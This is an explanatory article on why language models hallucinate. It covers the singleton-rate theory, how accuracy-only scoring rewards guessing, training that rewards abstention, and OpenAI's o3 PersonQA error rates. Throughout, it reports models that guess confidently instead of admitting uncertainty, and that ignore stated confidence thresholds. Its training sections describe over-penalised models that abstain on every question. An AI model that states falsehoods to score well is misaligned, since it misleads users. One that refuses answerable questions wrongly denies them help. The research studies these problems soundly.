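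The estimate goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, six of which belong to species she has seen only once. Turing's method estimates a 6% chance that her next bird will belong to a new species. The reasoning is that if she removed one of her 100 records at random, that bird's species would be missing from the other 99 only if the bird was one of the six, and the chance of that is 6 in 100. Statisticians call the probability that the next observation is something new the "missing mass".

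Theorem 3 of the *Nature* article combines this estimate with the classification argument. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of all the others, and that "I don't know" is also valid. A question whose answer is missing from the training data cannot have influenced training through that answer. We can therefore imagine picking the answer after training has finished. Whatever the model's verdicts on the candidate answers, it will on average get half of the test wrong for such questions. The misclassification rate is thus at least about half the missing mass, and doubling it gives the missing mass itself, which the singleton rate estimates. With a probability of at least 99%,

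err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples, and min|*E*_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays that number is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion training examples and a perfectly calibrated model, the calculation is:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.00% |
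| Less 2/364 | −0.55% |
| Less (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* | −0.50% |
| Less δ | 0 |
| Minimum error rate | 18.95% |

Kalai and colleagues derive both corrections in their supplementary information. The first is the ratio of valid to wrong answers, and its numerator is 2 because both the true date and "I don't know" are valid. The second allows for chance, since the singleton rate may differ from the missing mass and the model may guess unusually well. For a failure probability γ, this allowance is 6 ln(3*N*/γ)/√*N*. Setting γ to 1% gives a numerator of 34.2 + 6 ln *N*, which they round up to 35 + 6 ln *N*. The allowance is negligible for a very large training set but not for a small one. With a million examples, the minimum error rate falls to 7.7%, and with 100,000 the theorem no longer guarantees any errors.

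The main text of the article says that a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear once in the training data. This is approximately right but slightly too strong, because the second half of Theorem 3 describes a calibrated model that errs at most 19.99% of the time in this example. The model memorizes every answer in its training data. On unfamiliar questions, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the source does for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Adding abstentions to the training data would therefore not solve the problem, because a calibrated model copies how often the source abstains, regardless of what the model has learned.

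The 20% is hypothetical, and neither the *Nature* article nor Kalai and Vempala's paper reports a singleton rate for a real training set. The argument fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that birthdays in obituaries and details in the minutes of town meetings may often be singletons. Kalai and Vempala give two reasons why such facts may remain common even in a training set that covers most of the web. Developers remove duplicate documents, and in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears only once, however large the collection grows.

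### Poor models and invented references

A model can also misclassify statements because it represents a pattern badly, even if the pattern is easy to learn. A clear example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so its prediction is the same, although the first sentence should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If both sentences are equally common and these are the only two completions, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

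Letter counting is a modern example. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and the word DEEPSEEK may reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. OpenAI's preprint compares two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. V3 miscounted the Ds in the word, while R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled it out and counted correctly. A better model can eliminate errors of this kind, but not errors about unseen birthdays.

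The preprint names three other causes of error. Some problems, such as breaking a good cipher, would take any computer too long. Some prompts, such as asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, are unlike anything in the training data. Real training data also contain falsehoods, which models repeat. The theorems assume error-free data, so falsehoods should push error rates above the minimum.

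Invented references are harder to explain, because references should have a low singleton rate. Authors want readers to find their work, and even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, on an institution's website and in several indexes. Yet a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that included nonexistent cases, and OpenAI's preprint reports that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title for Kalai's own doctoral dissertation.

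This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum rate. Kalai and Vempala suspect that models lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else they learn. The *Nature* article similarly attributes the errors to poor representation, and notes that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles. Neither paper tests this explanation. If it is right, developers could reduce these errors with larger models or a database lookup, and singletons account for only some of the falsehoods that users see.

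### Experiments with small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They started with bigram models, which predict each word or name from the one before. Each model trained on 10,000 film facts listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, then generated the same number. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

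For a perfectly calibrated model, the theory predicts that the hallucination rate rises to nearly 100%. The difference does not refute the theory, because miscalibration also increased with the monofact rate, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration. But the difference does mean that the monofact rate alone is a poor guide to how high the hallucination rate will be. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the type of model and data, so they tested the direction of the effects and not the inequality.

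They then fine-tuned four small language models, two each from the T5 and GPT-2 families, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. The monofact rate in the training data ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models again hallucinated less when it was lower.

The second part of the theory implies that a model can hallucinate less if it is miscalibrated. To test this, Miao and Kearns repeated a randomly chosen 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training, which made the model overconfident about those facts. With a monofact rate of about 28%, the repetition reduced hallucination in the smallest T5 model by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy when asked for specific facts stayed about the same, although ordinary training would have continued to improve it slowly.

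The effect of repetition depended on its timing, which the theory does not explain. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. Repeating examples at both stages had little effect in any model. Today's chat assistants are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 40% figure may not apply to them.

These experiments support the claim that rare facts cause errors, since hallucination changed when Miao and Kearns changed the frequency of the facts. The evidence is limited to small, old models and artificial data. The journal also lists Kalai and Vempala, who devised the theory, as the two reviewers. They knew the mathematics well but had a stake in the result.

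### Post-training and search

The inequality in Theorem 1 holds for any language model, including a finished assistant, but it guarantees errors only if δ is small. Post-training can make δ large. If a model learns to say "I don't know" where its training text would have supplied a date, its output no longer matches that text, and the minimum error rate falls. Kalai and colleagues write that models should be poorly calibrated after post-training, because they should not hallucinate. Such a model could still state its confidence accurately, since δ does not measure that.

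In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and matched it much less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala reprint the charts to illustrate their theory, but they caution that their theorem uses a different kind of calibration from the one measured on a multiple-choice test.

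In a December 2025 talk on the OpenAI paper, Vempala said that nothing in principle prevents post-training from reducing hallucination to zero, but in practice it has not done so. In a test reported in the paper, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper's explanation is that most benchmarks reward guessing, which is a claim about incentives and does not follow from the singleton bound.

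Web search weakens the bound in another way. The proof of Theorem 3 assumes that the model has no information about answers missing from its training data. A system with search can get that information from an obituary, for example, so the singleton rate no longer sets a minimum error rate for the birthdays it can find. The preprint warns that search won't prevent every error, because it may fail to find an answer and does little for tasks such as letter counting.

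### Opposite readings of the same work

Many readers nevertheless took the preprint as proof that language models will always hallucinate. The trade publication Computerworld ran Gyana Swain's report under a headline saying that OpenAI had admitted hallucinations were mathematically inevitable. Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025) quoted the report's claim that the problem "cannot be solved through better engineering". McKissock (2025) also cited the report in *Hallucinations Are Inherent to AI*, a university library's advice to students and staff. The library's advice to check facts is sound whether or not hallucinations are inevitable.

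Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warned readers in the introduction not to take their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable. In its post about the preprint, OpenAI lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception and responds that models can abstain when uncertain. The *Nature* article describes hallucination as a product of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

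The misreading is understandable because OpenAI's post also says that some errors are inevitable even with labeled data and that accuracy will never reach 100%. A German news report, heise online's *OpenAI Paper*, presented hallucinations as unavoidable and quoted the post's explanation of why spelling errors disappear with scale while errors about arbitrary facts do not. That explanation concerns pretraining, and the post then says that later stages should ideally remove such errors.

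The preprint discusses rare information, the limits of current models, and problems too hard for any computer as causes of error in base models. These causes don't make hallucinations inevitable in a finished model. It can abstain on rare facts, better engineering enabled R1 to overcome the letter-counting problem, and the preprint counts "I don't know" as a valid reply to a request to break a cipher. Computerworld nevertheless listed all three as factors that make hallucinations inevitable, and FlowingData, a blog about data, reproduced the list.

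"Why Language Models Hallucinate" is therefore right about what it proves. Its broader claim that hallucination is not inherent deserves some caution, since three of its four authors have worked at OpenAI, which benefits if the public sees the problem as fixable. The claim is correct in the sense that a model can always abstain, but the same mathematics lets us estimate how often it would have to. In the birthday example, a model without search would have to say "I don't know" to about one question in five to avoid nearly all errors.

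## Why errors survive later training: the experiment on scoring rules

Models can still give wrong answers after post-training, which ought to teach them to say "I don't know" when that would avoid an error. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in November 2025 what PGGB stands for, each gave a different wrong answer, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". In the second half of their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to incentives. Developers judge models mainly by accuracy, and a model can score higher on accuracy by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know. If that is right, many of the errors left after post-training come from a choice that developers could reverse, whereas the lower bound on errors about facts that appear once in the training data comes from pretraining.

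### Why guessing pays

On a test scored by accuracy, a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove the general version. If each question has a correct answer among finitely many candidates, at least one candidate must have some chance of being right, whatever the model believes, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI pointed out in its preprint that this also holds for models that can search the web.

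The proof concerns test scores. Kalai and colleagues connect these scores to the models people use by arguing that developers consult benchmarks when they choose data, designs and training methods, so a technique that prevents errors but lowers accuracy somewhat is hard to adopt. They offer this as an observation about the industry and do not test it. In its post about the preprint, OpenAI is a little more cautious and concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

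### Ten benchmarks

To see how common accuracy scoring is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks that appeared on four influential leaderboards in June 2025. Nine give no credit for abstaining, including the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the software benchmark SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Even there, an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a reply containing an error. Under the grading instructions, a reply that gives no meaningful help gets a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets a 5 or 6.

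The review shows that accuracy scoring is the norm, but provides less evidence of how much it contributes to factual errors. Several of the ten benchmarks do not test knowledge of facts. SWE-bench checks whether a software patch passes its tests, and IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas. A model can fail either without making a false statement about the world. SimpleQA, which does test facts, provides better evidence. It counts abstentions separately, but Kalai and colleagues note that people often quote only its accuracy score.

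### The threshold rule

The traditional remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as SimpleQA's penalty score does and the American SAT once did. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, a model with a probability *p* of being right has an expected score from answering of

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 50% when *L* is 1, 75% when *L* is 3, and 90% when *L* is 9. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so guessing always pays. (OpenAI's preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which is a slip, since 2 gives a threshold of 67%.)

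Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If an abstention earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

No single penalty for errors suits every question. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. They therefore propose open rubrics, which include the scoring rules for errors and abstentions in the question. Under a closed rubric, which omits these rules, no single level of caution works well both on tests that reward guessing and on tests that punish it. An open rubric lets one model do well on both by adjusting how readily it guesses, much as students guess more in exams than in ordinary life.

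They also want the developers of major benchmarks to add open rubrics to their existing questions. They think separate hallucination tests have little influence because leaderboards rarely include them.

### The experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open or closed rubrics would give a developer more reason to adopt a technique that reduces errors. In February 2026, they ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They did not train any of the models.

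The technique, called the mitigation, makes a model answer each question twice and then check whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the model returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know". The table shows the average score per question, with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Closed rubric, no penalty | Closed rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
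|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with mitigation | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with mitigation | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with mitigation | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| with mitigation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

With no penalty, the score is the model's accuracy. Under a closed rubric, the mitigation cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 and GPT-5's from 0.49 to 0.42. With a penalty of 1, the score is accuracy minus the error rate, so the error rates can be calculated from the table. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from about 28% to 9%, and GPT-5's from about 44% to 14%. Although the mitigation reduced GPT-5's error rate by about 30 percentage points and its accuracy by only 7, a leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked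 GPT-5 lower with the mitigation than without it.

Under an open rubric, the mitigation raised every score in the table. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.71 to 0.73 without a penalty and from 0.46 to 0.55 with a penalty of 1. GPT-5 rose from 0.50 to 0.51 without the penalty and from 0.18 to 0.30 with it. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the mitigation, while measuring accuracy with a closed rubric discourages them from doing so.

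The result without a penalty is weaker evidence than it looks. Under an open rubric without a penalty, the model is told never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the mitigation there with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gain of one or two points comes from a second attempt at the question, not from abstaining. With a penalty of 1, the mitigation also helped under the closed rubric, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Penalizing errors therefore rewards caution even if the model does not know about the penalty.

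The particular advantage of an open rubric is that a cautious model need not score lower on accuracy tests. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions under the closed rubric. When the prompt told it to guess, its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46.

Stating the rule also reduced unwise guessing. Without the mitigation, stating a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the mitigation, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the attempted answers were wrong, although the instructions were to answer only if the model was at least 75% likely to be right. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but still far too little.

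### Whether models follow a stated rule

Other researchers have found that models respond even less to stated penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong.

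Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models how confident they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of 51%. The threshold for answering is 91% at a penalty of 10 and rises with larger penalties, but the model's choices matched the rule only 19% of the time. When the researchers applied the threshold to the model's reported confidence themselves, its average score rose from −0.69 to almost zero on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Doing this improved the scores of all ten models tested on that exam, though every score remained below zero. The reported confidence therefore contained useful information that the models didn't use when deciding whether to answer, but it was still too high.

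A model that abstains often may not be following the rule either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the wording from the *Nature* experiment on 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. An extra line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it.

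These models are much smaller than the four in the *Nature* experiment, which did respond to the threshold, so Moon's figures probably understate what leading models can do. But the figures show that an evaluator has to vary the threshold before concluding that a model follows it.

Moon also tried enforcing the threshold from outside the model. A program asked each model whether its answer was correct, adjusted the reply using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the adjusted probability exceeded the threshold. At a 50% threshold, the models answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. At 75%, they answered 17% and got 82% of those right. But the method did not always carry over to new questions. When Moon made the adjustment on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another, the average score at the 75% threshold was worse than a model would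 get by always abstaining.

### Training that rewards abstention

The most direct test of the incentive explanation is to train the same model under different scoring rules. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *TruthRL* with two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. One rule gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong answer or an abstention. The other rule was the same except that it gave 0 for an abstention. The table shows average results on four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without supporting documents. Responses that were neither right nor wrong were abstentions.

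| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, abstention scored as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama, abstention scored as neutral | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, before this training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, abstention scored as an error | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, abstention scored as neutral | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

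When abstention scored the same as an error, both models almost entirely stopped abstaining, and their error rates rose by about 10 percentage points even as their accuracy improved. When abstention was neutral, errors fell by more than half. Llama's accuracy fell about one point from its starting point, and Qwen's fell about four.

The difference comes from the training method, which samples several replies to the same question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Under the first rule, wrong answers and abstentions score the same, so the model learns nothing from a sample that contains only those. If the sample also contains a right answer, the abstentions become less likely. The second rule also favors right answers over abstentions, but it favors abstentions over errors when the sample contains no right answer.

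The experiment is strong evidence that scoring abstentions as errors can cause a model to guess. It does not show how much of the guessing by ChatGPT or Gemini comes from such scoring, because commercial developers combine many kinds of training and rarely publish the details.

Developers have some control over the trade-off through the size of the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on difficult mathematics problems with different penalties for wrong answers. Without a penalty, it got about 89% right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 cut errors by nearly half, to 6.25%, while correct answers fell only slightly, to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 cut errors to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of problems and got only about 63% right. These problems require reasoning, so the figures may not carry over to questions about obscure facts. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility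 Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports, across several models and datasets, that the reward for abstaining controls the balance between accuracy and hallucination.

Too large a penalty for wrong answers can make a model useless because it stops answering. In separate experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues on logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model abstain on every puzzle. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar collapse with a penalty of only 1. Early in training, a model gets many questions wrong, so abstaining often scores better than answering, and the model may stop attempting questions it could have learned to answer.

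Researchers have tried several ways to prevent this. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information. It first estimates how likely the model is to answer each question correctly, then gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions the model usually gets wrong. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives full marks for a right answer or an admission of uncertainty. A model could get a perfect score by always abstaining, but a second term in the training objective penalizes large departures from its original behavior. When this penalty was moderate, the model kept its original accuracy and abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

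Teaching one model to adjust to any stated threshold has proved harder. Moon trained a small model with thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. It answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 30%, where it should have answered at least as many. Its caution also depended on the wording of the prompt. At a threshold of 75% it answered 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 90%. Training on four thresholds made it answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same request for brevity still removed its caution.

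### Objections to changing the scores

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a closed rubric is closer to ordinary use. A developer could set a default threshold in the system message, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. But this works only if models apply the threshold reliably, and the default would still be a compromise between users who want a best guess and users who need to avoid errors. Kalai and colleagues also suggest that closed rubrics with penalties suited to each question could test whether a model recognizes, without being told, that a mistake would be serious.

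A second objection is that people may prefer confident answers. Mohamadi and colleagues observe that training on human preferences can treat abstention as unhelpful. If so, new scoring rules for benchmarks would leave another cause of guessing in place, one the *Nature* experiment does not address. Still, pressure from users and leaderboards evidently does not prevent developers from choosing caution. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of SimpleQA questions without being asked to, and Google later reduced guessing in Gemini.

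Checking answers also costs money. The mitigation needs two answers and a comparison instead of one answer, and the *Nature* experiment cost $2,779 to run. Training a model to abstain avoids this extra work on every question. Abstentions can also save computation if they are used to decide when to try again. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each mathematics problem to their most cautious model first and moved on to a less cautious one only if it abstained. This got 90% of problems right with an average of 1.58 attempts, close to the accuracy of a majority vote among 16 answers.

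The most basic objection to abstention is that it hides a model's ignorance without reducing it. The mitigation taught Gemini 3 Pro nothing, and it withheld some correct answers. But when a model abstains, users at least know to look elsewhere, and a developer can reward caution while also giving the model better information. When Wei, Yang and colleagues supplied Llama with retrieved documents, training that scored abstentions as neutral cut its error rate from 54.1% to 18.8% and raised its accuracy from 37.7% to 44.4%. Training that scored abstentions as errors raised accuracy further, to 52.2%, but cut the error rate only to 47.7%.

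## OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini: a system card that reported more errors

OpenAI acknowledged factual errors long before April 2025, when it released two models that did worse than their predecessor on one of its own hallucination tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) warned that GPT-4 "hallucinates" facts, makes reasoning errors and can be "confidently wrong". In one example, the model was asked about a guitarist called Elvis, the son of an actor, and chose Presley instead of Perkins. Most of the figures compared GPT-4 with the previous model, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher on OpenAI's internal factuality tests, which were designed to be hard, and 29 points higher on tests of whether it kept to a supplied text. A chart showed accuracy in nine categories of question but did not separate wrong answers from abstentions, so readers could not tell how often GPT-4 stated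 something false.

OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini in April 2025. Both are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reported hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on a test called PersonQA, compared with 16% for o1, the reasoning model that o3 replaced in ChatGPT.

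### The PersonQA results

PersonQA is OpenAI's internal set of questions about people, with answers based on publicly available facts. OpenAI had already used it in the o1 system card. Shortly after o3's release, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that, as far as he could tell, the company had shared no further details of the test. Without the questions, outsiders can't check the answer key or judge how obscure the people are. OpenAI says the test is meant to elicit hallucinations, so o3's 33% rate does not mean that a third of its everyday answers were false.

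The card also gives results for SimpleQA. The last two rows for each test in this table are calculated from the card's rounded figures.

| Test | Measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| | Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| | Neither right nor wrong | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| | Wrong, of questions attempted | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
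| | Hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| | Neither right nor wrong | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| | Wrong, of questions attempted | 48% | 51% | 80% |

These percentages appear to be shares of all questions, though the card's wording is ambiguous. If so, the hallucination rate is the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly, and the remainder after right and wrong answers is abstentions. The card describes both tests as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers", which suggests that OpenAI left abstentions out, but then the right and wrong answers would add up to 100%. For o1 on PersonQA, they add up to only 63%. OpenAI later broke down o4-mini's SimpleQA results the same way, with abstentions listed separately.

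The PersonQA result drew attention because it reversed earlier progress. According to a press report, *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025), the PersonQA hallucination rate was 30% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model. Both rates were higher than o1's but lower than o3's. Willison (2025) found the increase interesting but doubted that a score on an internal test justified dozens of headlines.

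When Willison quoted the card on April 21, its section on hallucinations listed only PersonQA. OpenAI later added SimpleQA, on which the scores of o1 and o3 are much closer, and remarked that the effect there "appears minor". OpenAI did not note this change in the section, and the PDF is still dated April 16, the launch date. The addition was useful because anyone can run SimpleQA, but it came after the initial press coverage.

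### More answers, right and wrong

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do poorly, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It explained o3's results by saying that the model "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate and more inaccurate claims. It added that "more research is needed to understand the cause of these results."

The figures fit this account. For every 100 PersonQA questions, o3 attempted about 29 more than o1, and it answered 12 more correctly and 17 more incorrectly. If o3 did exactly as well as o1 on the questions o1 attempted, it got about 41% of the additional ones right. We would expect this if o1 abstained mainly on questions it would probably have got wrong, and o3 guessed at them. However, the card has no question-by-question results, so o3 may also have missed some questions that o1 answered correctly.

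Which model did better on PersonQA depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nothing, o3 wins by 59 to 47. If a wrong answer loses one point, o1 wins by 31 to 26. They tie when a wrong answer loses about 0.7 points. A leaderboard based on accuracy would have shown only an improvement, and OpenAI deserves credit for also reporting the error rate in the system card.

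The observation that o3 makes more claims does not explain why it abstained less. Its training may have scored abstentions as errors, a rule that encouraged guessing in the *TruthRL* experiment. But the card describes o3's training only in general terms, so this explanation is speculative.

### The launch post of the same day

In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) wrote that external experts found o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult, real-world tasks. It said o3 did especially well in programming, business consulting and creative ideation. The post linked to the system card but did not mention hallucinations.

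The two documents are consistent because the experts judged demanding, open-ended work, whereas PersonQA tests memory for facts about people. A model can become better at writing and checking programs without learning more facts about people. A model that declines to write a program also fails the task, so o3's greater readiness to answer would rarely have counted against it in the experts' judgment.

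The models probably also had different tools. In ChatGPT, o3 can search the web and run code, and the experts found its responses easier to verify partly because they included web sources. OpenAI later said that it runs PersonQA and SimpleQA without browsing.

The graders and what they counted also differed. On PersonQA, any answer that contradicts the recorded fact counts as wrong, however little the mistake matters. The experts decided which errors were major, and these could presumably include a bug or a flawed business plan as well as a false statement. OpenAI did not define a major error in the post or give the number of experts or tasks. OpenAI also did not report how many errors o1 made, so "20 percent fewer" could mean a fall from 10 errors per 100 tasks to 8, or from 50 to 40.

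Both claims can therefore be true, but they were not equally prominent. A customer who read only the announcement would have learned that o3 made fewer major errors than o1, but not that its error rate had doubled on a test of facts about people.

### The safety evaluations hub

On May 14, 2025, four weeks after releasing o3, OpenAI opened a web page that compared its models on four kinds of safety test, including tests for hallucination. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) says that system cards describe a model at launch, while the hub lets the company share results "on an ongoing basis". OpenAI said it would update the page periodically and replace tests that no longer showed meaningful differences between models. It also said that the hub contained only a subset of its safety results.

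For hallucinations, the hub gave accuracy and error rates on SimpleQA and PersonQA, the same measures as in the o3 card. eWeek reported that error rates across models ranged from 13% to 52% on PersonQA and from 41% to 86% on SimpleQA. OpenAI said it expected web browsing to improve some of these results. Showing the models side by side made it easier to notice when a new model did worse than an old one, although OpenAI still chose and ran the tests.

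OpenAI did revise the hub. A tutorial online by February 2026, *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, describes a version with a newer variant of SimpleQA and an additional set of tests for harmful content. It is unclear whether OpenAI still maintains that comparison. ConductAtlas, which recorded changes to OpenAI's safety page, reports that by late summer 2026 the page was directing readers to a "deployment safety hub" instead. This newer site, *Deployment safety*, is mainly a list of system cards, and OpenAI was still adding to it in autumn 2026.

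Error rates are harder to follow over time through a list of system cards, especially when the tests change. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, included SimpleQA but not PersonQA. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed only one test under hallucinations, which measured performance in cases flagged by users. That test may reveal more about mistakes that bother people, but its results cannot be added to the series of PersonQA scores that showed the increase from o1 to o3.

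### Whether reasoning training raises error

The o3 card prompted researchers to ask whether training a model to reason makes it less factual. The card is poor evidence that it does, because o1 is also a reasoning model and had a lower PersonQA error rate than GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Comparing a model before and after reasoning training is a better test.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, made such comparisons with open models. They distinguished three ways of turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model. Developers can train it on worked examples of long reasoning, often written by a stronger model. They can use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Or they can do both in that order, as DeepSeek did with R1. The researchers had the models answer questions from memory, using SimpleQA and TriviaQA,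 an easier set of trivia questions. The table shows some of the changes in accuracy.

| Reasoning training | Model before and after | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% to 28.5% | 76.8% to 79.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base to MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% to 1.8% | 45.4% to 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B to DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% to 5.9% | 64.1% to 58.5% |
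| Examples only | Llama 3.1 8B to its R1-trained version | 7.2% to 3.9% | 63.2% to 47.2% |
| Examples only | Llama 3.3 70B to its R1-trained version | 21.9% to 16.9% | 74.1% to 75.2% |

All four models trained both on examples and with reinforcement learning became more accurate on both tests, though some gained less than a percentage point on SimpleQA. The three models trained only with reinforcement learning all became less accurate on TriviaQA, and the five trained only on examples became less accurate on average across the two tests.

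Yao and colleagues identified two behaviors behind the losses. In "flaw repetition", a model repeatedly restates the same faulty reasoning in different words. In "think-answer mismatch", its final answer does not follow from its reasoning. Models with only one stage of training were also less well calibrated.

This study does not explain the o3 result, because it measured accuracy, not the error rate. OpenAI's o3 was more accurate than o1 on both of the company's tests, so it was an improvement by the study's measure.

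*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) tested many of the same models on three other benchmarks and found that hallucination rates rose sharply after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning examples. The comparisons included DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the pair in which Yao and colleagues had found an improvement. The choice of tests may account for much of the disagreement. One of the three benchmarks, HaluEval, tests whether a model can judge if a given text contains a hallucination, so a high "hallucination" score there means that the model judged poorly, not necessarily that it made false statements itself.

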